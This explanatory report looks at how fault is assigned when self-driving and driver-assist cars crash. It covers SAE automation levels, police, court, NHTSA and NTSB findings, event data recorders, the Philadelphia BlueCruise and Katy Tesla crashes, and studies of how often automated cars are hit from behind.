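# Who is at fault when a self-driving car is rear-ended, overridden or hands back control just before a crash

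## What does it mean for the software to be in control, and what is fault?

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by software, and in some cities taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When one of these vehicles crashes, news reports tend to call it a self-driving accident, even when another driver hit it from behind, the person in the driving seat had overridden the software by pressing a pedal, or the software had handed control back to that person a few seconds earlier. Who is at fault depends on what job the software had at the time of the crash. It also depends on who is asking, because a police officer, a jury, an insurer and a safety agency each mean something different by fault.

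### Whose job it is to watch the road

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, according to who performs the "dynamic driving task". This task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, managing speed, watching for hazards and responding to them. It does not include choosing the destination or route.

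The most important distinction for questions of responsibility is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, controls both steering and speed. It can recognise and respond to only some of what may happen on a road, so the driver must watch the road, supervise the system at all times and step in as soon as it falls short. This applies even when the system allows hands-free driving. BlueCruise does so on certain mapped highways, but Ford tells owners in the manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, quotes that line in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

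From Level 3 upwards the technology is an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, within the conditions its maker designed it for. A person using a Level 3 system may stop watching the road but has to stay ready to respond to a request to take over, which regulators call a transition demand, and has to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to be ready to respond to either, so the person in the driving seat is a passenger and may sleep. If no one takes over, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. Level 5 is the same but without limits on where and when the system can drive.

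The level describes a person's role, even if they perform it badly. In SAE International's example, somebody who falls asleep in the driving seat of an engaged Level 3 car must still answer a request to intervene. Likewise, a Level 4 system does not become Level 2 when the company testing it puts a safety driver, an employee who supervises the system, on board. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify the choice. The level applies to the feature engaged at the time, so one car may be at Level 0 on a side street, Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 while it parks itself.

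The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some companies had mistakenly filed Level 2 systems as automated driving systems (ADS) in their crash reports, and the reverse. Even a correct classification doesn't settle liability, since SAE International describes the roles it defines as technical, not legal.

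In this report, the software was in control if it was engaged and handling at least part of the driving at the moment in question. A Level 2 system handles steering and speed, while the driver is still responsible for watching the road. SAE International advises against the word "control" because lawyers use it in several senses ("actual physical control", "ability to control") that have little to do with an engineer's control loop, and because saying that the driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority over the car. The objection is fair, but the word is too common to avoid, and it does little harm if it keeps one narrow meaning.

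### Four situations under one label

For example, an ADS may be holding a car at a red light when a driver looking at a phone runs into it. The software is driving, in the sense that it is applying the brakes, but it does nothing to cause the crash.

Suppose that the ADS brakes hard in moving traffic and the car behind hits it. The software was driving here too, but its conduct is relevant to fault. It may have braked because a child had stepped into the road, or it may have braked for nothing, which engineers call phantom braking. The damage to the bumper would look the same in both cases. It also matters which system braked. In an ADS, emergency braking is part of the driving. In a car that a person drives, with or without Level 2 assistance, automatic emergency braking is a separate safety function that acts for a moment, and SAE International does not count it as driving automation.

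In a handback, the software is driving and returns control to a person, with or without a warning, and a crash follows. Fault then depends largely on how long the person had to respond.

The person may also have intervened by choice. A takeover returns the whole driving task to the person, but an override may leave the software doing part of it. BlueCruise stays active while the driver adds steering input, as long as the car remains in its lane. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to a hands-on mode but stays on. So the software may still have been helping to steer when the driver overrode it. SAE International also allows Level 4 systems to delay disengaging, for example in the middle of a tight curve, until the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged in driving.

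Investigators use vehicle data recorders to help separate these cases, but crash counts often combine them. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report a sufficiently severe crash if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. A crash in which the driver took over ten seconds before impact therefore appears in the same data as one in which an ADS was stopped at a red light.

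"The software was not in control" and "the software was not at fault" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The ADS at the red light was in control and, on any ordinary view, blameless. An ADS that brakes for nothing and is hit from behind was also in control, but its maker may well share the blame. Neither company can defend itself by saying that its software was not driving. After a handback or a full takeover, a company can say so, and it may be true of the moment of impact. But if the system hands back control half a second before a collision, the person has no time to do anything useful, so the fact that the software was no longer driving is very little excuse.

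### What different bodies mean by fault

At least seven kinds of finding go by the name of fault, or reach the public as if they did.

| Finding | Who makes it | The question | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic citation | A police officer | Did someone break a traffic rule? | Usually a fine |
| Negligence | A civil court | Did someone fail to take reasonable care, and did that cause harm? | Damages |
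| Product defect | A civil court | Did a flaw in the design, manufacture or warnings cause harm? | Damages from the maker or supplier |
| Criminal guilt | A criminal court | Did the prosecution prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt? | Punishment |
| Insurer's allocation | Claims staff | How would a court probably divide this? | Payment of claims |
| Safety defect | NHTSA | Does this type of vehicle carry an unreasonable risk? | Typically a recall |
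| Probable cause | The NTSB | Why did this happen, and how can others prevent the next one? | Recommendations |

The citation is the quickest of these to arrive but the least conclusive. In December 2017, motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson collided in San Francisco with a Chevrolet Bolt in self-driving mode that had begun a lane change and then returned to its lane. Marchant and Bazzi recount in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020) that the police report attributed the crash solely to Nilsson, but he sued General Motors and reached an undisclosed settlement. The settlement doesn't prove that the company was negligent, but it shows that the police report did not end the dispute.

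To issue a citation, police also need someone to cite. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer or operator when an engaged ADS breaks a traffic rule. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), the state considers these notices when it makes decisions on permits.

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Product liability concerns the product rather than someone's conduct, and Greenberg Traurig lists three theories a claimant might use. A design defect is a flaw in the plan that affects every car built to it, such as an algorithm that fails to predict how pedestrians behave. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan, such as a faulty sensor. Failure to warn means not adequately disclosing the system's limits.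 A claimant can sue the driver for negligence and the manufacturer under product liability for the same injury. These claims fall mostly under state law because Congress has passed no liability statute for self-driving cars.

NHTSA also uses the word "defect", but for a different purpose. The agency looks for a risk across all vehicles of a type and seeks to have them repaired or taken off the road. It leaves courts and states to divide the blame for any single crash.

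The NTSB's "probable cause" is likely the easiest term to misread, because it sounds like a verdict. The board states that it does not assign fault or blame, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Because its purpose is prevention, it often makes recommendations to parties that nobody in the case is likely to sue. After its BlueCruise investigation, for example, it asked the US Department of Transportation to write guidelines for partial automation.

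### Causes and percentages

Civil claims for negligence and for defective products both require proof of causation, which usually has two parts. First, the injury would not have happened without the conduct or defect. Second, the injury must be the kind of result that made the conduct or defect dangerous, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. A crash can have several causes that meet both requirements. Under the rule of comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility for an injury by percentage among those who caused it.

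Suppose a car with Level 2 assistance is on a highway when the system brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge. The driver is reading a message and does not press the accelerator to override the braking. A van following much too closely hits the car from behind and injures a passenger in the car. A jury values the passenger's injuries at $1 million and decides that the tailgating, the false braking and the driver's inattention were each necessary for the crash. It assigns 50 percent of the fault to the van driver, 30 percent to the manufacturer and 20 percent to the car's driver. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, they pay the passenger $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 respectively. If the car's driver had suffered the same injuries instead, the driver's own 20 percent share of the fault would reduce the award to $800,000.

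If the car had instead braked so abruptly that even an attentive driver could not have overridden it in time, reading the message would have been just as careless but would have made no difference. The driver's share of the fault would fall to zero, and the jury would have to divide the full 100 percent between the van driver and the manufacturer.

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot struck a semitrailer turning across its path near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which the board attributed to overreliance on the automation. The board added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. The finding involves three parties but assigns them no percentages,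 because the board does not apportion liability.

### One crash, several answers

Several of these bodies dealt with a more recent crash. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode was travelling at about 72 mph through a highway work zone in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. The driver in front of the Ford swerved around two stopped cars, but the Ford hit the nearer one and drove it into the other. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford's data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

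Pennsylvania State Police announced nine charges against the Ford's driver, ranging from homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence to careless driving and prohibited texting, according to the list NBC Philadelphia published. Newsday reported that the case was still pending in March 2026, with no trial date. Causation may matter there too. The Associated Press' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged* (2024) reports the defence lawyer's remark that Pennsylvania law requires a court to find that the intoxication played a causal role, not just that the driver was drunk.

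The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, whose effects cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, likely from a phone. It listed her speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's poor integration of its speed-management feature with BlueCruise, which allowed her to go that fast in a work zone. NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after this crash and a similar one in San Antonio, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis. Ford told CNN, in a report that KVIA carried, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise".

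Ford's statement and the NTSB's finding can both be true. Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it was worried about false alarms and phantom braking in fast traffic. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford said it would not expect that system to detect a stationary car with enough certainty to brake at night and at high speed. On this account nothing broke, so the dispute is about whether the design was good enough, which a claimant alleging a design defect would ask a jury to decide.

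The other answers are also compatible. A guilty verdict would not clear Ford, because the criminal court is trying only the driver. A recall would not by itself excuse the driver, who had a duty to stay sober and supervise the Level 2 system. If the prosecution failed to prove one element beyond reasonable doubt, she would be acquitted, but the NTSB's probable cause finding would stand. A civil jury could assign a percentage of fault to both the driver and the company.

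Accounts of the Philadelphia crash differ on where the stopped cars were. The Associated Press, citing investigators, put the struck vehicle on the shoulder. NBC Philadelphia reported that the first car had broken down on the left shoulder and partly in the left lane. The NTSB places both cars in the left lane. The difference would matter to a jury deciding whether the stopped drivers were partly at fault. The NTSB listed the position of the stationary car, whose driver was impaired by alcohol, as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, but it listed no similar factor for Philadelphia.

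## How do investigators establish who was driving at impact?

The first evidence usually comes from the person in the driver's seat. After the San Antonio crash of February 2024, the Ford's driver told police that BlueCruise was on. About two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The car's data supported his first statement but not his second. NTSB investigators found that in the last five seconds before the crash, he looked through the windshield for at most 0.4 seconds in total and mostly looked at the centre screen. They needed several recorders to learn this because each stores different data and some failed.

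### What each recorder keeps

Nearly every new car has an event data recorder (EDR) in the module that controls the airbags. When acceleration changes suddenly, the recorder saves data from the seconds before and during the crash. US rules do not require carmakers to fit one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of model-year 2021 passenger vehicles have EDR capability. For cars that have one, the rules long required five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second. In December 2024 NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second.

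San Antonio police retrieved the Ford's EDR data themselves. The data showed an impact at 74.7 mph, with neither pedal pressed and no evasive steering. That fits either a car on BlueCruise or an inattentive driver using ordinary cruise control. No US rule requires an EDR to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and the 2024 amendment did not change this.

Ford had chosen to record more. A driver-monitoring module logged the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second and kept one photograph of him, taken two seconds before impact. It also stored the monitoring system's own assessment, with medium to high confidence, that the driver was attentive throughout, which would have led anyone without the gaze data to believe him.

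A second module should have stored what the car's sensors detected, whether the car warned the driver, and images from the forward camera. In San Antonio, it saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights still flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the data was missing. The same type of module worked in Philadelphia, but it saved only two seconds of data before impact and its images had very low resolution, which limited what investigators could learn about how the car ahead of the Ford had swerved away.

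Manufacturers also receive telemetry, data that a car sends them wirelessly. One Ford programme took a reading every second, but its San Antonio data ended five and a half minutes before the crash, and it captured none of the Philadelphia trip. A second Ford programme sent its last San Antonio reading six seconds before impact. It logged changes of driving mode but not whether the driver or the system made them, which the two sides may dispute after a handback.

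Tesla collects far more telemetry than Ford, but its data also has gaps. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or a similar device fires. The car also needs a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes, and NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry.

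The other vehicle may have no useful data. The NTSB could not download anything from the airbag module of the 1999 Honda in San Antonio, so a laboratory examined the car's rear bulbs instead. A hot filament stretches when a crash jolts it, and one had stretched, so that light had been on at impact. The laboratory could not tell whether it was the brake light or the parking light.

United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries outside the US apply, address more directly who was driving. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a type of ADS that the driver can override at any time, according to the text on MarkLines. These vehicles need a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which records mode changes and other events separately from the EDR. It stores an "occurrence flag" for each listed event, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes one for an abandoned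 lane change. According to Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, the working group defines the task as recording system status, malfunctions and failures in a way that can establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of both the system and the driver.

The UN group wants the data mainly to monitor safety performance and to identify when the automated system was in control, and it regards liability as a secondary use, according to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. The UN regulation on EDRs, published on EUR-Lex, sets minimum requirements for what they collect and how well the data survive a crash, but it leaves the tools for retrieving the data to national or regional rules.

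This work is still going on. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) advised the British government on what a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) should record under a broader UN regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 160* lists a paper that was before the working group in May 2026 on what collision investigators need to know about mode transitions.

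### When only the manufacturer can read the data

For the two BlueCruise crashes, Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from its own modules, and it needed a special tool from a supplier for the driver-monitoring module. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford cooperated, but it did not learn of the San Antonio crash until nearly two weeks after it happened, from an online forum post. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after that crash, when the NTSB asked about it.

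This arrangement gives a possible defendant control over access to the evidence. A manufacturer can benefit from that without falsifying anything, by publishing a favorable detail early and releasing the rest only when a court or an agency demands it. It may also fail to find data that exist. In the Florida lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*, a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said could not be found (FlowingData, 2025).

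The NTSB first asked for standard data on automated control systems in 2017, after the Williston crash. In letters of April 2026, the NTSB (2026) closed those requests as "Unacceptable Action" and made a new one. It wants NHTSA to require event data recorders (EDRs) in new cars with Level 2 capability to record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred. Police can already read many EDRs, so they would be able to find out whether the system was engaged without asking the manufacturer. NHTSA had planned a first step towards adding such data to its EDR rule but dropped it.

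### The Katy crash

At about 8:03 p.m. on Friday 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 reached the end of Rose Hollow Lane in Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. The car continued straight and crashed through the front of a house. Martha Avila, 76, who was inside, died of her injuries. The driver, a 44-year-old man alone in the car, had minor injuries.

He told the authorities that he had been using Tesla's Autopilot, according to a constable's office statement reported in Texas Public Radio's *Houston law firm says it plans to sue Tesla* (2026). The sheriff's office used the broader phrase "an automated driving assistance system". On 20 June, ABC News's story on the crash, by Hemingway and Pereira (2026), was titled *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed*. By 22 June, a version of the story was titled *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes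 into house, woman killed* and had a note that ABC had updated it for clarity. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a separate Level 2 system that, unlike Autopilot, also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals.

That Monday NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, and Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, wrote on X that the driver had overridden self-driving by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%". He added that the car was doing 73 mph in the crash and that the pedal was still down afterwards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe*. Transport Topics noted that he provided no evidence and paraphrased him as saying that the system "wasn't engaged", which differs from saying that the driver had overridden it.

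Avila's family sued Tesla and the driver on Tuesday 23 June, asking for more than $1 million and for punitive damages. According to Covering Katy News, their petition alleges that Tesla's systems were defectively designed, did not monitor the driver properly and lacked adequate warnings. It also alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated without a command from the driver. Two days later the sheriff's office said it had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction but was still investigating.

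Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. He had been delivering food and said he changed the music on the touchscreen and then "passed out", according to the arrest affidavit summarised in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The affidavit also says nobody touched the brake in the minute before the crash.

The driver let investigators download the car's data, including video, speed logs and pedal readings. FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* describes the sequence they reconstructed. FSD had been driving between deliveries without incident. As the car approached a side street, FSD signalled left and the steering wheel began to turn left. Then the accelerator went down, the wheel turned right, and the car headed for the end of the road. The criminal complaint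 also describes an earlier press of the accelerator, which carried the car through a stop sign, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*.

An EDR that stored only five seconds could have shown the high speed and the pedal position, but it would have missed most of this sequence, including the earlier stop sign and abandoned left turn. Investigators also needed video and logs to determine what maneuver FSD had planned.

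*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released by the NTSB on 15 July, states that the driver had FSD engaged at the time of the crash, that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On this evidence, the driver and Tesla were both partly right. FSD was on, as he had said, and he had overridden it, as Tesla had said. Electrek explains that pressing the accelerator in a Tesla lets the driver set the speed while FSD keeps steering. FOX 26 Houston went too far in reporting that, according to the records, the driver's claim "wasn't true", but his claim was incomplete because it left out the override, which is a major omission.

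Some coverage of the NTSB report went too far in the other direction. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, accurately reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator, but the headline in Fortune said that the car "was actually being steered by a human". The NTSB had described an override by the accelerator and had not said who was steering. According to court records, the wheel turned right, but published accounts of those records do not establish whether the driver's hands or the software turned it. The wheel's angle alone would not settle this, so investigators would also want to know whether the car had measured any force from the driver's hands. Pearl (2026), in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash*, wrote more carefully that the finding exonerates FSD "in a way" but leaves questions.

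The NTSB is independent of Tesla, but its report and Tesla's account both rest on electronic data from the same car, and Tesla is a party to the investigation. Covering Katy News nonetheless called the report independent confirmation of Tesla's account. Security camera footage provides a separate check on the car's path but cannot show the pedal's position. The family's lawyers want to analyse the data themselves, and one of them told ABC News that Tesla's cars send a "collision snapshot" to the company's servers after a serious crash (*Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman*, 2026).

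In mid-July the driver was still in jail, unable to post a $150,000 bond, with his next hearing set for 10 August.

### Why the pedal was down

A pedal sensor measures the pedal's position, not whether the driver meant to speed, mistook the accelerator for the brake or had lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. The difference could decide the criminal case, because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, meaning that the driver knew of a serious risk and consciously disregarded it. Recklessness is much harder to establish if the driver believed he was braking, though he may still have been careless.

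Prosecutors told the court that he was "completely sober, awake, and alert", in a bail motion that Covering Katy News obtained. They also have searches from his phone, including "Tesla FSD too timid", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). The searches suggest he was impatient with the software, which helps explain why he might have pressed the accelerator at a stop sign. They are weaker evidence that he meant to hold it down while heading for a house.

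Electrek's Fred Lambert thinks the driver panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. He argues that people who find FSD too slow get used to keeping a foot over the accelerator, so they press it in an emergency. The phone searches fit this theory about as well as they fit the prosecution's. So does Tesla's statement that the pedal was still down after the impact, since a driver who thinks he is braking will keep pressing when the car doesn't stop. But this is Lambert's inference, and the driver has not said he confused the pedals.

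Some evidence counts against the driver's account that he passed out. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Those results make several medical explanations unlikely, but they don't rule out an ordinary faint or falling asleep. The presses at the stop sign and the left turn, seconds earlier, suggest he was awake then, if he made them on purpose.

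The family alleges unintended acceleration, and a fault in the pedal's electronics could in principle produce a false reading in the log. Investigators found no mechanical fault, stuck pedal or obstructing floor mat, so there is no evidence for the family's theory so far. An independent examination of the raw data and the pedal could test it.

Published accounts leave the timing of the accelerator press unclear. FOX 26 Houston reports that the accelerator reached 100 percent "within six seconds", while Electrek reports that the driver held it to the floor for about six seconds. A slow, steady press and a sudden stamp might point to different explanations. Investigators should be able to tell from the log which it was, but not what the driver was thinking.

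### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

The Katy crash is unusually well documented. The best evidence of how often first reports prove correct comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot. The agency reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use at the time of the crash or leading up to it.

NHTSA analyzed 446 crashes up to August 2022 in detail, using in-car video, event data recorder (EDR) data, Tesla's logs and other information. For the 510 later crashes, which were reported under the Standing General Order, it relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some.

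| NHTSA's category | Detailed analysis | Later analysis | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a low-grip road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver inadvertently overrode the steering | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involving the FSD Beta version | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
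| Excluded: unrelated to Autopilot, or not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: indeterminate | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA excluded 377 of the 956 crashes, or 39 percent. In 246 of those, about a quarter of all the crashes, it found that another vehicle was at fault, that Autopilot was not fully engaged, or that the crash was unrelated to Autopilot. An early report that Autopilot was involved is therefore weak evidence that Autopilot caused a crash. This seems at least as true of the fatal crashes, since NHTSA excluded 15 of the 29, though the numbers are small.

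After the exclusions, 579 crashes remained, so such reports can't be assumed to be usually false. Among these crashes was a pattern of frontal collisions that NHTSA judged attentive drivers could have avoided. That pattern led the agency to find a safety defect. Not all of the remaining crashes can be blamed on the software alone, because NHTSA was concerned about both inattentive drivers and a design that did too little to keep them attentive.

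In the 111 steering-override crashes, a useful comparison with Katy, the driver appears to have switched off Autopilot's steering without meaning to, or without noticing, while its cruise control kept the car moving. A manufacturer could truthfully say that the driver had overridden the system, but NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail and considered the key factor to be the driver's disengagement coupled with Autopilot's design. An "override" in a crash log describes an input, so investigators still have to find out whether the driver understood its effect.

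NHTSA could not classify 66 of the 446 crashes in the detailed analysis, or 15 percent. The share was lower in the later group, at 13 percent, even though NHTSA had less evidence for those crashes. This is probably because it often accepted Tesla's narrative in the later group, attaching a confidence level to its assessment when it had no video or logs to check. If so, some of those classifications are only as reliable as the narratives. NHTSA has since opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting, which covers late reports and whether the reports include all the required and available data.

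NHTSA set aside 165 crashes that it attributed to another vehicle, which made sense because it was looking for a defect in Autopilot. But its published table does not show how many of the Teslas were hit from behind, or whether they had braked for a good reason first.

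## Are automated cars hit from behind unusually often?

Since 2014, companies that test automated driving systems in California have had to report every collision, however slight. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reports that another vehicle ran into the back of the automated car in 73 percent of the crashes in automated mode. The share for human drivers is far lower, but to find out whether automated cars drive in a way that gets them hit, researchers need to compare the number of such crashes per mile with a fair rate for human drivers.

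### Share and rate

Suppose human drivers in a city have 50 crashes in ten million miles, including 10 in which another vehicle hits theirs from behind. A fleet of automated cars drives the same distance on the same streets and has 20 crashes, also including 10 in which its car is hit from behind. These crashes make up 50 percent of the fleet's total and 20 percent of the human drivers', but both groups are hit from behind once per million miles. The fleet's share is higher because it had 30 fewer crashes of other kinds, such as running into the car ahead. If other drivers had hit the fleet's cars from behind only 8 times, the fleet's share would still be higher than the human drivers', at 44 percent (8 of 18), even though its rate would be lower.

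The pattern was similar for Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs taxis with nobody in the driving seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers. Of the 64 crashes that seemed serious enough for a police report, 13 were two-vehicle crashes in which the other driver hit the Waymo from behind. That is 20 percent, compared with 11 percent for human drivers. Per million miles, however, Waymo's cars had 0.26 such crashes and human drivers had 0.43.

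### What the California reports showed

The earliest studies compared crash rates unfairly. In 2015, Schoettle and Sivak calculated 9.1 crashes per million miles for automated cars, based on only 11 crashes, and 4.1 for conventional cars. In 2017, Favarò and colleagues calculated 23.8 and 2.0. Goodall points out that both teams compared automated crashes of any severity with human crashes serious enough for a police report. The study by Favarò and colleagues is still useful for its account of how the crashes happened. In most of them, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually when the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped, according to the summary in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

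Boggs and colleagues found in 2020 that cars in automated mode were more likely to be in rear-end crashes than cars under manual control. But *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that they did not specify whether the automated car was in front or behind.

Teoh and Kidd made a better comparison in 2017, using human crashes that cameras had recorded whether or not anyone called the police. Google's cars crashed far less often overall, 9.7 times per million miles against 27.6 for human drivers. But other drivers hit them from behind more often, 7.1 times per million miles against 2.7, so both the rate and the share of rear-end strikes were higher. The human sample contained too many young and old drivers, who crash more, and Teoh and Kidd appear not to have corrected for this.

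Goodall did correct for it, and included every company testing in California. He reviewed 256 crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020 and compared them with a US research programme that recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. He weighted the human results to match the ages of licensed US drivers.

| Vehicles | Struck-from-behind crashes per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
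|---|---:|---:|
| All automated test cars | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, mostly in central San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |

At face value, other drivers hit the automated cars from behind nearly five times as often as they hit human-driven ones. The total includes 18 crashes in which a person had taken over just before the impact. Goodall counted these as automated-mode crashes, partly because in many late takeovers the car stood still from the takeover until the collision. Leaving them out lowers the overall rate to 14.5, still four times the human average. Waymo's rate barely changes, but the rate for Cruise, which was then General Motors' driverless taxi company, falls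 from 43.6 to 33.1.

In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles from California police records, matching the crashes by the conditions in which they happened. According to Jang's summary, crashes of the automated vehicles were less likely than those of human drivers in most matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent while turning. Matching helps separate the effect of automation from that of conditions such as darkness. But both groups contained only crashes, so without mileage the method cannot show how often other drivers hit automated cars from behind. The automated group also combined cars that drive themselves with cars that a person must supervise.

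### What has happened since companies removed the safety driver

More recent studies focus on cars with no safety driver and exclude the most minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same metropolitan areas, excluding freeways.

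On this measure, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. Because there were only 13 such crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often. The result is good evidence that Waymo's cars are not hit from behind far more often than human-driven cars, but weaker evidence that they are hit less often. It is much clearer that Waymo's cars run into the vehicle ahead less often than human drivers do. They did so only twice, a rate 91 percent lower. Reductions of this size raised the share of crashes in which Waymo's cars were struck from behind.

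Waymo publishes more recent figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same parts of the same cities would have had about 169 front-to-rear crashes in which someone was injured. Waymo's cars had 88, or 48 percent fewer. They had 34 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with an expected 57 for human drivers. These are the company's own calculations, but it takes its crash data from reports that NHTSA publishes and offers the data for others to check.

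The reduction was much larger for other types of crash, including 96 percent for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has roughly half as many rear-end crashes as expected, so their share alone is a misleading measure of how often they happen.

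However, Waymo's front-to-rear category includes crashes in which its car hit the one ahead. In a two-vehicle rear-end crash, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck, and the human benchmark counts both, so about 85 of the 169 expected cases would be vehicles hit from behind. If Waymo's cars still hit others only twice for every 13 times that others hit them, as in Teoh and colleagues' data, they would have been hit from behind in about 76 of the 88 actual crashes, only about 10 percent below the expected number. For airbag crashes, the same calculation gives about 29 for both the expected and actual numbers. This rough calculation ignores pile-ups and relies on a ratio from a small sample, but it suggests that most of the improvement comes from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle ahead, and that other drivers may be hitting Waymo's cars about as often as they hit anyone else.

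An earlier Waymo study is consistent with this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

Evidence on other companies is more limited because most do not publish how far their driverless cars travel. Teoh and colleagues found that 7 of Cruise's 41 more serious driverless crashes were front-to-rear, a smaller share than Waymo's, but they could not calculate a rate per mile without mileage data.

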